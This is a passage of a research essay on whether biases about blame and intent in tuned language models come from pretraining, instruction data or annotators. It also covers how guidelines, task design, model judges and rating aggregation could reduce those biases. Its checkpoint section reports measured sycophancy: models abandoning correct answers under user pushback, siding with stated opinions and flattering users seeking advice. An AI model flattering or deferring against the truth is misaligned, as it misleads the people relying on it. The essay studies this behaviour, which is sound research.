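A difference between a base model and its tuned version may come from annotators, but it may also come from a pretraining tendency that tuning brought out, from answers in the tuning data that another model wrote, or from chance. Researchers have tried to separate these causes by swapping instruction data between base models, testing a model after each stage of training, and training reward models on the same preferences from different starting points. They were studying other biases, so applying their results to blame and intent is an inference.

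### Swapping instruction data

Early evidence that tuning makes models more biased seemed strong. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared base and tuned models on three biases in reasoning and choice, scored from −1 to 1, where positive scores match the human bias. For the certainty effect, a preference for sure gains over risky ones worth more on average, the score was 0.03 for the base Mistral-7B and 0.29 for the tuned version. It was 0.00 for GPT-3 and 0.67 for a version tuned on instructions and human feedback.

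In one check, however, they gave the base Mistral model a few unrelated questions with answers to show it the format, and its certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31 without any tuning. The bias may therefore have already been present when the model couldn't yet do the task. The other base models' scores stayed low even with examples.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used a better design, which they call cross-tuning. They took two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two instruction datasets: Tulu-2, a set of conversations with an assistant, and Flan, which combines over a thousand language tasks. They tuned each base model on each dataset three times with different random seeds, then scored the models on 32 biases. Models tuned on the same data should have similar scores if instruction data shapes the biases, and models with the same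 base should have similar scores if pretraining does.

The silhouette score measures how much closer each model is to its own group than to the other group. It is 1 for perfect separation and about 0 when the groups overlap completely.

| Grouping | Silhouette, one score per bias | Silhouette, one score per scenario | Average distance within and between groups (one score per bias) |
|---|---|---|---|
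| Random | 0.014 | 0.006 | 1.25, 1.27 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 | 1.24, 1.28 |
| By base model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 1.18, 1.33 |
| By a clustering algorithm | 0.104 | 0.052 | 1.20, 1.33 |

Grouping the models by base model separated them better than grouping by instruction data, and it scored at least as well as the groups found by a clustering algorithm. But the separation was weak, since models with different bases were only about 12 percent further apart than models with the same base. Instruction data also had a statistically significant effect in the scenario-level comparison.

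The pattern recurred in six public models that other teams had built from Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B. The silhouette score was 0.096 when the models were grouped by base model and 0.014 when they were grouped by instruction data. But there are only ten ways to split six models into two groups of three, so the lowest p-value a permutation test could give was 0.1, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

### The biases closest to blame

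Thirty of the 32 biases come from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024). Its benchmark casts the model as a manager and compares its answers to two prompts that differ only in the feature meant to trigger the bias. Four of the biases concern how people explain conduct and its results. Hindsight bias makes past events seem more predictable than they were. Negativity bias is the benchmark's name for the negativity effect. Self-serving bias is taking credit for successes while blaming circumstances for failures. The fundamental attribution error is explaining other people's behavior by their character rather than their situation.

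These are the averages over three training runs, with the lowest and highest run in brackets:

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight | 0.09 (0.07 to 0.12) | 0.05 (0.05 to 0.06) | 0.24 (0.11 to 0.42) | 0.24 (0.00 to 0.38) |
| Negativity | −0.20 (−0.68 to 0.10) | 0.28 (0.02 to 0.61) | −0.19 (−0.45 to 0.21) | 0.09 (0.04 to 0.12) |
| Self-serving | 0.09 (0.00 to 0.22) | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.16) | 0.06 (0.01 to 0.12) | 0.16 (0.03 to 0.30) |
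| Fundamental attribution error | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.00) | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.01) | −0.01 (−0.01 to 0.00) | 0.03 (−0.01 to 0.06) |

Itzhak and colleagues treat scores within 0.088 of zero as noise, and every result for the fundamental attribution error falls in that range. Hindsight bias depends mostly on the base model. T5 scores 0.17 higher than OLMo on average, while changing the instruction data shifts the score by only 0.02. Negativity bias seems to depend mostly on the instruction data. Models tuned on Flan score 0.38 higher than those tuned on Tulu-2, while changing the base model shifts the score by only 0.09.

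Given the spread between runs, each of the two larger differences is only about two standard errors from zero, so neither is well established. Still, they show why a conclusion about 32 biases together may not hold for the one an auditor cares about. Relying on a single run can also mislead, since one run of OLMo on Tulu-2 had a negativity score of −0.68 and another had 0.10.

None of these tests measures the outcome effect or the side-effect asymmetry. The hindsight test comes closest, because hindsight bias has a suspected link to the outcome effect. The test for the fundamental attribution error has the model answer both as the person who took a controversial action and as an observer, then compares the answers. It doesn't vary how the action turned out.

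### How both findings can hold

The 2023 study compared tuned models with base models, while the 2025 study compared tuned models with one another. Tuning can raise a bias score even if the choice of tuning data hardly matters, because almost any instruction data may teach a model to answer questions and so reveal biases it learned in pretraining. Itzhak and colleagues describe this as a *latent* bias that becomes *observed* after tuning.

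Belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by how believable its conclusion is, fits that account fairly well. In the original models, tuning moved the score for valid arguments from −0.03 to 0.50 in T5 but from 0.04 to −0.32 in OLMo. After the researchers swapped the datasets, OLMo still averaged −0.23, while T5 averaged 0.08, which is positive but within the noise threshold.

Cross-tuning can reveal only the effects of differences between datasets, which seriously limits its use in an audit of blame. If the people who wrote both datasets call harmful side effects intentional far more often than helpful ones, all four combinations of base model and dataset could learn the same asymmetry, and swapping the data would change nothing. This is quite likely because the side-effect asymmetry is so widespread. To detect its influence, researchers would need an instruction dataset that lacks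 it.

The experiment also has smaller limitations. The researchers tuned the models with LoRA, which trains a relatively small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, and this may bias the results toward pretraining. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture, so a difference between them might not come from their pretraining text. The researchers swapped only instruction data, so they didn't test the effect of preference pairs.

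### Testing every checkpoint

Researchers can see when a behavior appears by testing the checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, from the end of each training stage. In November 2026, Yang and colleagues did this for sycophancy in three families of small models whose developers had published the checkpoints and most of the training data. They measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, how often it sided with an opinion the user had stated, and how much it flattered users who asked for personal advice.

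| Sycophancy test | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answers | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% |
| Sides with stated opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% |
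| Flatters in personal advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

After supervised fine-tuning, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92 percent of its score after preference tuning. Preference tuning raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it in four others.

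The 92 percent figure sometimes understates the effect of preference tuning, because it includes sycophancy that the base model already had. In Tülu's opinion test, supervised fine-tuning added 12.7 points and preference tuning 7.2, more than a third of the total rise. In log-odds, which account for the smaller room for increase near 100 percent, the two stages added almost the same amount (0.77 and 0.72). Tülu's increase from preference tuning was the largest among the nine comparisons, so it doesn't overturn the general result. In OLMo's opinion test, the biggest rise, 11.7 points, came after preference tuning, during reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers.

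The results most relevant to blame come from 2,000 posts on r/AmITheAsshole whose authors the forum had blamed. Each model had to give a one-label verdict, and these are the percentages of posts on which it cleared the author:

| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.2% | 81.7% | 54.2% | 65.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 99.7% | 88.4% | 90.6% | 90.2% |
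| Tülu 3 8B | 80.0% | 95.2% | 99.1% | 99.4% |

Yang and colleagues warn that the base models nearly always gave the same label whatever the post said, so their figures don't measure moral judgment. The final Tülu model may also simply favor one label, since it cleared both sides in 99.7 percent of the conflicts presented from two perspectives. SmolLM3's verdicts varied more, and preference tuning considerably reduced how often it cleared the author. Unusable answers, which counted as not clearing the author, rose from 10.9 to 17.4 percent, but that rise accounts for less than half of the drop.

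When the models gave free-form advice on the same posts, preference tuning had large effects in different directions. In OLMo, it raised the share of answers that validated the author from 74 to 88 percent and the share that avoided direct advice from 66 to 84 percent, but it lowered the share that accepted the author's framing from 88 to 71 percent. Only validation on these posts counts towards the overall flattery score. An audit that reported a single score could therefore miss a change in how a model handles blame.

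### What the training data adds

To look for sycophancy in the training data, Yang and colleagues found a direction in each model's internal activations that separated answers agreeing with a user from answers disagreeing. They then measured how far training examples lay along it. In all three model families, the chosen answers in the preference pairs lay 0.020 to 0.025 further towards agreement than the rejected ones. For scale, SmolLM3's supervised examples averaged 0.025 and its pretraining text averaged −0.069. The preference data therefore slightly favored sycophancy, even where preference tuning didn't make the model more sycophantic.

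The supervised examples had similar scores on average, and the models saw 7 to 43 times as many of them as preference pairs. This supports blaming the supervised data, but the number of examples doesn't measure their influence, since strong optimization can turn a small preference into a large change in behavior. The direction also seems to capture more than sycophancy, since the highest-scoring dataset in two of the three families consisted of math word problems.

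### Model-written data as a hidden route

A habit that appears during supervised fine-tuning may still have started with annotators, because much of the supervised data in these families came from larger models already tuned on preferences. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't trace this influence, since the developers of those models don't publish detailed training recipes.

Suppose annotators' choices lead one model to call a careless harm intentional in 88 percent of its answers. A second developer uses those answers as instruction data, and the second model learns to do the same. If the second developer's own preference pairs are neutral, testing every checkpoint will correctly show that the habit appeared during supervised fine-tuning and did not change afterwards. Human preferences still contributed to it, because the first model learned the habit from annotators' choices.

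The preference stage doesn't necessarily use human feedback either. One group of OLMo's pairs is labelled "llm_judged", and one SmolLM3 dataset has two versions of the language model Qwen3 in its name, which suggests that models wrote its answers. To check human choices, Yang and colleagues scored about 1,000 pairs of replies written by Reddit users. The reply that other users preferred scored further towards agreement in 52 to 53 percent of pairs, and the average difference in score was 0.006 to 0.010. These users favoured agreement only slightly, but paid annotators may choose differently.

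An auditor who records who wrote each answer should therefore also record who or what made each choice. With enough human-written answers, the developer could tune one copy of the base model on those and another on model-written answers to the same prompts. If the asymmetry appeared only in the second copy, the developer would next examine the model that wrote that copy's training answers.

### Same preferences, different starting models

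A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model, so it can inherit values that its annotators never expressed. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) looked for such values in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They had reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

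One study compared ten public reward models built from either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma language models. Llama-based models gave relatively high rankings to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while Gemma-based models favored words about relationships, such as "friends". The difference was moderate (d = 0.40 to 0.43). In one pair from the same developer, trained on the same preferences, the Llama-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom", while the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love".

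In a controlled test, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical preferences and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two models narrowed early in training, then leveled off about a third of the way through without closing. With a different dataset, they varied the number of pairs from 13,000 to 106,000. More data reduced the gap, and roughly 100,000 pairs largely eliminated it. But reward models built from Qwen still differed from the others after 100,000 pairs. Two reward models from another developer differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, perhaps because their training method is designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities.

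The reward models learned from the same choices, so the annotators who made those choices can't have caused the models to differ. This design isolates the effect of the starting model, but it doesn't fully isolate pretraining, because both starting models had already been instruction-tuned and earlier annotators may have influenced them. However, the versions from before instruction tuning showed the same split in the probabilities they gave to words about achievement and relationships, which makes pretraining a likely source.

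The narrowing gap also shows that preference data affects the reward model. Whether it would have as much effect on judgments of blame is uncertain, because few pairs in a general dataset concern anyone's conduct. If 1 percent do, a set of 100,000 pairs contains only 1,000 judgments about conduct, and the starting model may determine much of how the reward model handles other cases of blame. A reward model that favors calling harmful side effects intentional is therefore weak evidence that its annotators did. As with cross-tuning, an asymmetry shared by every starting model would produce no gap.

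### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether annotators' asymmetries transfer to models. To run one, researchers would measure annotators' asymmetries, train one model on labels from people with large asymmetries and an otherwise identical model on labels from people with small ones, and compare the two models.

The first difficulty is forming the groups, because some people score high on any test partly by luck. Each annotator should therefore judge matched scenarios in two sessions, with different stories each time. The researchers would use the first session to assign people to groups and the second to estimate how much the groups differ. If scores from the two sessions correlate at 0.5, groups that differ by 2 points in the first will differ by only about 1 in the second.

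Annotators with a small asymmetry may also be more careful or use the rating scale differently, so the groups should be similar in consistency and in their ratings of ordinary answers. Random assignment would give a cleaner comparison. For instance, a random half of the annotators could receive a definition of "intentional" as "trying to bring about", if that definition changes their choices. Random assignment may be the only practical option for the side-effect asymmetry, because so few people lack it.

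Both groups would then choose between the same pairs of answers, including a fixed number about harmful and helpful side effects. People or a base model should write the answers, to close the hidden route through models already tuned on preferences. Everything else in training should be identical. Two further versions of the dataset would make the results easier to interpret:

- In a *neutral* version, coin flips replace the choices on pairs about side effects. A model trained on it shows how much asymmetry comes from the starting model and the rest of the data.
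- In an *exaggerated* version, the choices on those pairs have a very strong artificial asymmetry. If even this doesn't change the model, the training setup can't transmit the habit, and a null result from the human labels means little.

The researchers should repeat every condition with several random seeds and at least two base models. By the formula used earlier for annotators, detecting a difference of 0.2 takes about four runs per condition if the standard deviation between runs is 0.1, and about 70 if it is 0.42, as it was for OLMo's negativity scores on Tulu-2.

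To measure transfer, let $A$ be the asymmetry in a group's recorded choices and $M$ the asymmetry in the resulting model's answers to new stories. Both are differences in log-odds between the harmful and helpful versions. The transfer ratio is

$$T = \frac{M_{\text{high}} - M_{\text{low}}}{A_{\text{high}} - A_{\text{low}}}$$

Under the idealized reweighting formula, tuning adds $\beta$ times the annotators' log-odds to those of the starting model. The starting model's asymmetry cancels in the subtraction, so $T$ should equal $\beta$.

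Suppose the high-asymmetry group chooses "intentional" 75 percent of the time for harmful side effects and 35 percent for helpful ones, and the low-asymmetry group does so 60 and 50 percent of the time. Their asymmetries are 1.72 and 0.41. If tuning at strength 1 produces models with asymmetries of 2.6 and 1.9, then

$$T = \frac{2.6 - 1.9}{1.72 - 0.41} \approx 0.53$$

About half of the difference between the groups passed into the models. But if the model trained on the neutral version has an asymmetry of 1.7, then these annotators' judgments about side effects account for only 0.9 of the 2.6 that an auditor observes.

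The evidence for transfer would be strong if training on high-asymmetry labels produced the largest asymmetry with both base models, the neutral version produced the smallest, and the differences also appeared in stories unlike those in the training pairs. If the differences appeared only in similar stories, the models would have learned something narrower than a general habit of judgment.

Evidence against transfer would require the two groups' recorded choices to differ clearly, the exaggerated version to work, and the whole confidence interval for the difference between the models to fall within a range chosen in advance as negligible. If the recorded choices didn't differ, the habit would have disappeared during annotation, before training. If the reward models differed but the tuned language models didn't, the transfer would have failed at the last step. Testing instruction data would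 require a separate version of the experiment in which the two groups write demonstrations instead of choosing between answers.

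## Reducing the asymmetries through guidelines and task design

Before collecting labels, a developer can try to weaken an asymmetry by changing the annotators' instructions, or by changing which parts of a story they see and when. Either way, the developer first has to decide whether to ask annotators for their own view or to have them apply a rule.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call these approaches descriptive and prescriptive annotation. They compared the two by randomly splitting 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and having every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. In the table, a κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a κ of 1 means complete agreement.

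| What annotators received | Average agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| A question about whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition did not improve agreement between annotators, so a one-line definition of "intentional" may not improve it much either. The detailed guidelines made annotators consistent, but that doesn't mean the rules are fair, because annotators who all apply a slanted rule will also agree with one another.

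Asking annotators for their own views suits an audit, because the matched-scenario test is meant to measure how they judge without a rule. Training labels for intent usually need a rule that settles whether "intentional" covers only what a person meant to bring about or also what they knew would happen. A rule also suits blame for accidents, because Kneer and Machery found that most people assign equal blame for equal conduct when they compare two cases side by side. People are more divided over punishment, so a developer who needs punishment labels could collect annotators' own views and preserve the disagreement in the data.

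### How instructions can introduce an asymmetry

A guideline might tell annotators to mark a harm as intentional whenever the person foresaw it, but not mention benefits. Annotators will then apply the rule to the chairman who harms the environment and fall back on everyday usage for the one who helps it. They will agree with one another, but the labels will show a stronger Knobe effect than they would without the rule. The rule should cover any foreseen effect, good or bad.

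A written rule is at least open to inspection, as Röttger and colleagues point out, so people outside the project can object to it. But no guideline covers every case, and annotators fill the gaps with their own judgment. Many moderation datasets have no instructions about intent at all, so annotators judge it by habit.

*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes recording which guideline each label relied on, which most annotation projects don't do. With that record, an auditor could check whether annotators apply the rule about foresight to harms but not to benefits.

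Worked examples can influence annotators too. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, examined 14 datasets that crowdworkers helped write after reading instructions with a few examples. On average, 73 percent of the examples for a dataset shared the same word pattern, as did about 61 percent of the items in the finished dataset. In a test with ten participants, 68 percent of questions about durations used "how long" when the instructions included examples, compared with 38 percent when they didn't. For another task, "What is the name" appeared in 32 percent of questions written with examples and 8 percent of those written without.

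These results concern how people word their answers, so they apply more directly to written demonstrations than to blame labels. If every sample answer explains a harm with "he knew and went ahead anyway", annotators may repeat the phrase whenever something goes wrong. Parmar and colleagues didn't test whether examples also change people's verdicts. Writing examples in matched pairs would still be sensible, where the two differ in whether the side effect is harmful or helpful, or whether the ending is good or bad.

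One suggestion is to give each worker a random sample from a growing pool of earlier contributions, which would vary the wording. In a project about blame, however, an unbalanced pool would also pass on the annotators' own asymmetry.

### Changing what annotators see

In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń ran ten experiments with 2,043 people to test several ways to weaken the outcome effect. In their main story, Ms. Russel houses fruit pickers beside a river that flooded two years ago. This year she spends the money for flood barriers on new kitchens. Either the river stays low, or a sudden downpour floods the houses and kills a worker and his two children. In a second story, John speeds through a usually deserted intersection while testing a repaired car, and either meets nobody or injures another driver.

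The table gives the difference in blame between the bad and the neutral ending (d). The p-values come from tests of whether each method shrank that difference, using pooled data from both stories.

| What people read or did | Flood | Driving | Pooled test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read one ending | 0.70 | 0.52 | |
| Rated the risk before learning the ending | 0.56 | 0.68 | p = 0.34 |
| Compared both endings side by side | 0.49 | under 0.28 | p = 0.007 |
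| Read both possible endings, then which one happened | 0.48 | not detectable | p = 0.009 |
| Read an expert's estimate of the risk | 0.38 | 0.40 | p = 0.027 |

The fairest comparison for the people who read both possible endings of the flood story is a group in the same experiment who read only one. The difference in that group was 0.94, so describing the other ending roughly halved it.

*Stating the risk* left the smallest gap in blame for the flood story, but helped less with the driving story. The expert put the chance of a flood at 5 percent, and people then judged Ms. Russel about equally negligent whether or not the flood happened. More than half still rated the flood as more likely than 5 percent, so a more prominent figure might work better. Real prompts rarely include the odds, and a figure invented by a developer would largely determine how careless the person looks, which could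 introduce a new bias. When nobody knows the odds, annotators can list the warnings that were available at the time.

*Describing the other ending* takes only a sentence, such as "The river could also have stayed low, as it had the year before." *Comparing full versions* takes more work, because someone must write the missing version and annotators must read both. Over 60 percent of participants gave the lucky and unlucky farm owners identical blame, so the remaining difference came from a minority. Some of those who gave identical ratings may have done so only to look consistent, but that hardly matters for training labels, because the developer wants consistent ratings.

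*Hiding the outcome* until annotators have rated intent and blame prevents it from influencing those ratings. A developer can then reveal the outcome but keep the original ratings. Kneer and Skoczeń didn't test this version. Their participants rated only the risk in advance, which didn't reliably reduce outcome-driven blame, and rated blame after learning the outcome.

Hiding the outcome from annotators can't remove the side-effect asymmetry, because the chairman knows about the harm when he decides. An annotator who doesn't know about the harm can't judge whether he caused it intentionally.

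Asking separate questions about knowledge, intention, outcome and blame shows which judgments the outcome affects, but doesn't by itself remove the effect. Kneer and Skoczeń's participants answered separate questions about risk, negligence, blame and punishment, and the outcome effect still appeared. In *They should have known better*, people judged a driver's negligence, causal role and intention, as well as how much blame and punishment she deserved. The outcome affected blame only slightly, mostly through judgments of negligence, but affected punishment substantially. A single question about how badly she had behaved would have merged these judgments.

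All these results come from psychology experiments, and Kneer and Skoczeń's participants were Americans recruited online who read only one or two stories. An annotator who labels hundreds of items a day may stop noticing a stated risk or an alternative ending.

Halving the effect of outcome on blame would still leave yes-or-no labels noticeably skewed. Suppose blame ratings are normally distributed and annotators choose "at fault" for half the cases that end well. If bad outcomes raise blame by 0.70 standard deviations, annotators would choose it for 76 percent of otherwise identical cases that end badly. If they raise it by 0.38, the figure would be 65 percent. A pilot would need about 1,200 annotators to detect that reduction reliably if each read one version of one story, but fewer if each read several stories in rotation.

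### A sample guideline

Suppose a user writes that her friend Sam asked her whether he could start running again six weeks after a knee operation, though his knee still hurt. She told him to run through the pain, as she had once done with a sore ankle, and didn't ask what his surgeon had said. Sam went running, tore the repaired ligament and now needs another operation. She asks whether it was her fault.

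A vague instruction such as "Say whether the user caused harm, how serious it was, and whether she is to blame" could lead annotators to choose the label "severe harm, at fault". If Sam had come home unhurt, the same instruction could lead them to label the same advice "no harm, not at fault".

The rewritten instruction has annotators judge the advice before they learn what happened to Sam:

| Rewritten instruction | Label it should give |
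|---|---|
| **Ending hidden.** What was the user trying to bring about? Choose "unclear" if the text doesn't show it. | Sam's return to running |
| What did she know about the danger when she gave the advice? | He had recently had an operation and was in pain |
| Would a sensible person who knew the same things have given this advice? | No, it was careless |
| How much blame does she deserve for giving it, from 0 (none) to 4 (as much as for deliberate harm)? Give 1 for well-meant but careless advice, or 2 if there was a clear warning sign. | 2 |
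| **Ending shown.** What happened to Sam? | He tore the ligament |
| Does the ending reveal anything new about what she wanted, knew or did? If so, quote it and revise your answers. If not, leave them alone. | Nothing new, so blame stays at 2 |

The guideline should include the version in which Sam comes home unhurt as a worked example, with the same labels except for what happened to him. Annotators need the final question because an ending can contain real evidence, such as a remark that Sam had shown her the surgeon's warning beforehand. But the question can also reintroduce the outcome effect, so the developer should check whether annotators raise the blame more often after bad endings than after good ones, and whether the passages they quote justify the increase.

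Hiding the ending from annotators won't work for preference pairs, because the answers usually mention the injury. Annotators can instead check whether an answer blames her as much as it would have if Sam had been fine, and whether it invents a motive. They should prefer an answer that tells her she meant well but should have sent him to his surgeon over one that clears her completely or one that accuses her of not caring. The injury can still affect the rest of the answer, since she may now want to apologize or help Sam get to his appointments.

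### Letting a model apply written principles

A developer can also give a language model written principles and have it choose between answers in place of annotators. Anthropic introduced a version of this method, called constitutional AI, in 2022. The method makes the standard explicit and saves a lot of labor, but the principles have to cover the cases that matter.

The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, its published principles for how it wants its models to behave, came out in 2024 and included the default "Assume best intentions from the user or developer", according to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. If a model judge applied that default to blame, it would interpret the user's motives charitably but not those of the colleague she complains about. A more even-handed principle would attribute to each person in the story only the aims that the text supports.

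OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions to exercise good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation. A new subsection describes how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's view of what people intend (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). The Spec also limits such inferences and warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026). When a request is ambiguous, the model should ask for clarification where needed or offer a safer alternative.

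This guidance mainly concerns what a user wants from the model now. A judge needs a separate principle for deciding whether she meant to hurt Sam last month. The worked examples matter too. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have answers that several considerations already settle, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. An example about blame in which a malicious person causes a disaster has the same weakness, and one in which the person is careless but well-meaning would be more instructive.

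Publishing a principle doesn't guarantee that models follow it. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes OpenAI's acknowledgment that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents an evaluation suite that measures how well models follow the Spec. A similar suite could include matched scenarios to check whether a model applies a principle equally to good and bad outcomes.

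### Testing the model judge

A tuned model used as a judge may have an asymmetry from its own training. It may show a Knobe effect, like the tuned models that Raimondi and colleagues tested, or it may err in the opposite direction from annotators and attribute bad motives too rarely. A single judge may also label an entire dataset, leaving no labels from other annotators to offset its bias.

The auditor can test the judge with the same matched scenarios as the annotators, in the format the judge will use in practice. For the side-effect asymmetry, the judge chooses between two answers that differ only in whether they call the effect intentional, for the harmful and helpful versions of several new stories. For the outcome effect, it chooses between a blaming and an excusing answer about the welding accident, with and without the burn. The auditor should swap the order of the answers, vary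 the wording, and run each test with and without the written principle.

Suppose the principle defines "intentional" as "trying to bring about", and the judge makes these invented choices:

| | Chooses "intentional", harmful version | Chooses "intentional", helpful version | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the principle | 90% | 45% | 2.40 |
| With the principle | 30% | 10% | 1.35 |

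The principle removes less than half of the asymmetry in log-odds, but it could change the tuned model much more. If the starting model gives each answer half the time, then by the reweighting formula, tuning at strength 5 on the judge's original choices would make it call the harmful side effect intentional almost always and the helpful one 27 percent of the time. With the principle, those shares would fall to about 1 percent and almost zero, because the judge now prefers "not intentional" in both versions and tuning amplifies that preference. The auditor should therefore report which answer the judge prefers in each version as well as the difference between the versions.

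Hiding the ending is easier with a model judge than with people. The developer can delete the ending from the prompt, ask what the person intended and how careful they were, and then provide the full story in a new conversation. The developer can also test both endings in separate conversations, so that the model's first answer can't affect its second. If its answers blame the user only when Sam gets hurt, the developer can send the case to a human reviewer.

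## Reducing the asymmetries through aggregation and reward correction

After annotators label the data, a developer can still choose how to combine the labels and can correct the reward during training. Most ways of combining labels work best when annotators make different mistakes. Correcting an asymmetry that nearly all annotators share requires another method, usually comparison with an outside standard for what the label should have been.

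### Why voting can't remove a shared bias

Suppose the guidelines define "intentional" as "trying to bring about", and each annotator independently mislabels a careless harm as intentional with probability $p$. In a panel of $n$ annotators, where $n$ is odd, the majority is wrong with probability

$$P(\text{majority wrong}) = \sum_{k > n/2} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

| Chance that each annotator is wrong | Majority of 5 wrong | Majority of 25 wrong |
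|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 85% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% |

Majority voting helps when most annotators would get the item right and hurts when most would get it wrong. It can also widen an asymmetry. If annotators choose "intentional" for 60 percent of harmful side effects and 40 percent of helpful ones, a majority vote of 25 annotators widens the 20-point gap to about 70 points. Training on the vote shares instead of the winning label avoids this widening but keeps the original 20-point gap.

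These figures assume independent errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk raise the possibility that the judgments of annotators who work under the same conditions may shift in the same direction. If everyone on a team mislabels careless harms 20 percent of the time on calm days and 60 percent on stressful ones, and half the days are stressful, each annotator is wrong 40 percent of the time overall. The majority vote of 25 annotators working on the same day is then wrong 42 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent if their errors were independent.

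### Adjusting for each annotator's harshness

Some annotators are simply harsher than others, and statistical models handle that well. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, had 11,143 US crowdworkers answer ten questions about social media comments, such as whether a comment dehumanizes a group. The resulting Measuring Hate Speech corpus has 50,070 comments. Their model is

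$$\ln\frac{P(\text{rating } k)}{P(\text{rating } k-1)} = h_c - d_q - s_j - t_k$$

The left side is the log-odds that annotator $j$ gives comment $c$ the rating $k$ rather than $k-1$ on question $q$. The comment's hatefulness is $h_c$, the question's difficulty is $d_q$, and $t_k$ is the extra difficulty of reaching rating $k$. The annotator's "severity" is $s_j$. Annotators with high severity require a comment to be more hateful before they flag it, so they flag fewer comments, which is the opposite of what the word suggests.

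Estimating severity requires annotators to rate some of the same comments. Each annotator rated 20 ordinary comments and six from a common reference set, and each ordinary comment was assigned to four annotators. This overlap linked all the annotators in one network. The estimates had a reliability of 94 percent for both comments and annotators.

None of this corrects harshness that all the annotators share. Adding the same number to every $h_c$ and every $s_j$ leaves the predictions unchanged, so if all the annotators became harsher, the change would appear in the model as more hateful comments. Eckes and Jin (2021) define severity as scoring consistently too low compared with either a group of raters or benchmark ratings, and only the comparison with a benchmark can reveal harshness that all the raters share.

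In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answer the same questions, and fixed the comments' scores at the values estimated from human ratings. Measured against those scores, all nine models flagged hatefulness more readily than the median human rater. A scale built from the models' ratings alone ranked comments much as the human scale did (a correlation of 0.92), so checking only the ranking would have missed the shift.

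A single severity figure also can't describe an annotator who blames harshly only after bad outcomes. Sachdeva and Boudol let each model's severity vary with the group a comment targets, and found that all nine models were especially quick to flag comments about Muslims. A similar term for bad outcomes would show which annotators are more influenced by them than their colleagues are. Measuring the average effect among equally bad acts would still require matched scenarios or some other standard.

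Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applies the same idea to reward models. The method converts a reward $r$ into a prediction of annotator $j$'s own score, $a_j r + b_j$, and pulls each person's slope and offset towards the average. An annotator's own estimate gets the weight

$$\omega_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V_j}$$

where $\tau^2$ is the true variation between annotators and $V_j$ is the uncertainty of that estimate, so people with few ratings end up closest to the average. On PRISM, the typical error in predicting someone's ratings fell from 25.5 to 23.3 points out of 100. The share of pairs ranked correctly stayed at 68.3 percent, because stretching or shifting a scale doesn't change which answer scores higher. If a reward model prefers an unfair accusation to a fair reply, it will go on preferring it after this correction.

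### Keeping disagreement visible

When annotators disagree about blame, a developer may want to decide openly whose view counts. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, built a system for this from 107,620 comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five of 17,280 annotators. Their model predicts how each annotator would rate a new comment. The developer specifies a jury, say six women and six men. The system samples many such juries from the annotators, averages the predicted ratings within each jury, and takes the median of those averages.

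The predictions missed individual annotators' ratings by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicts the same rating for every annotator. When 18 moderators of online communities composed their own juries, the choice of jurors changed 14 percent of the classifications. The system can also search for the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a decision.

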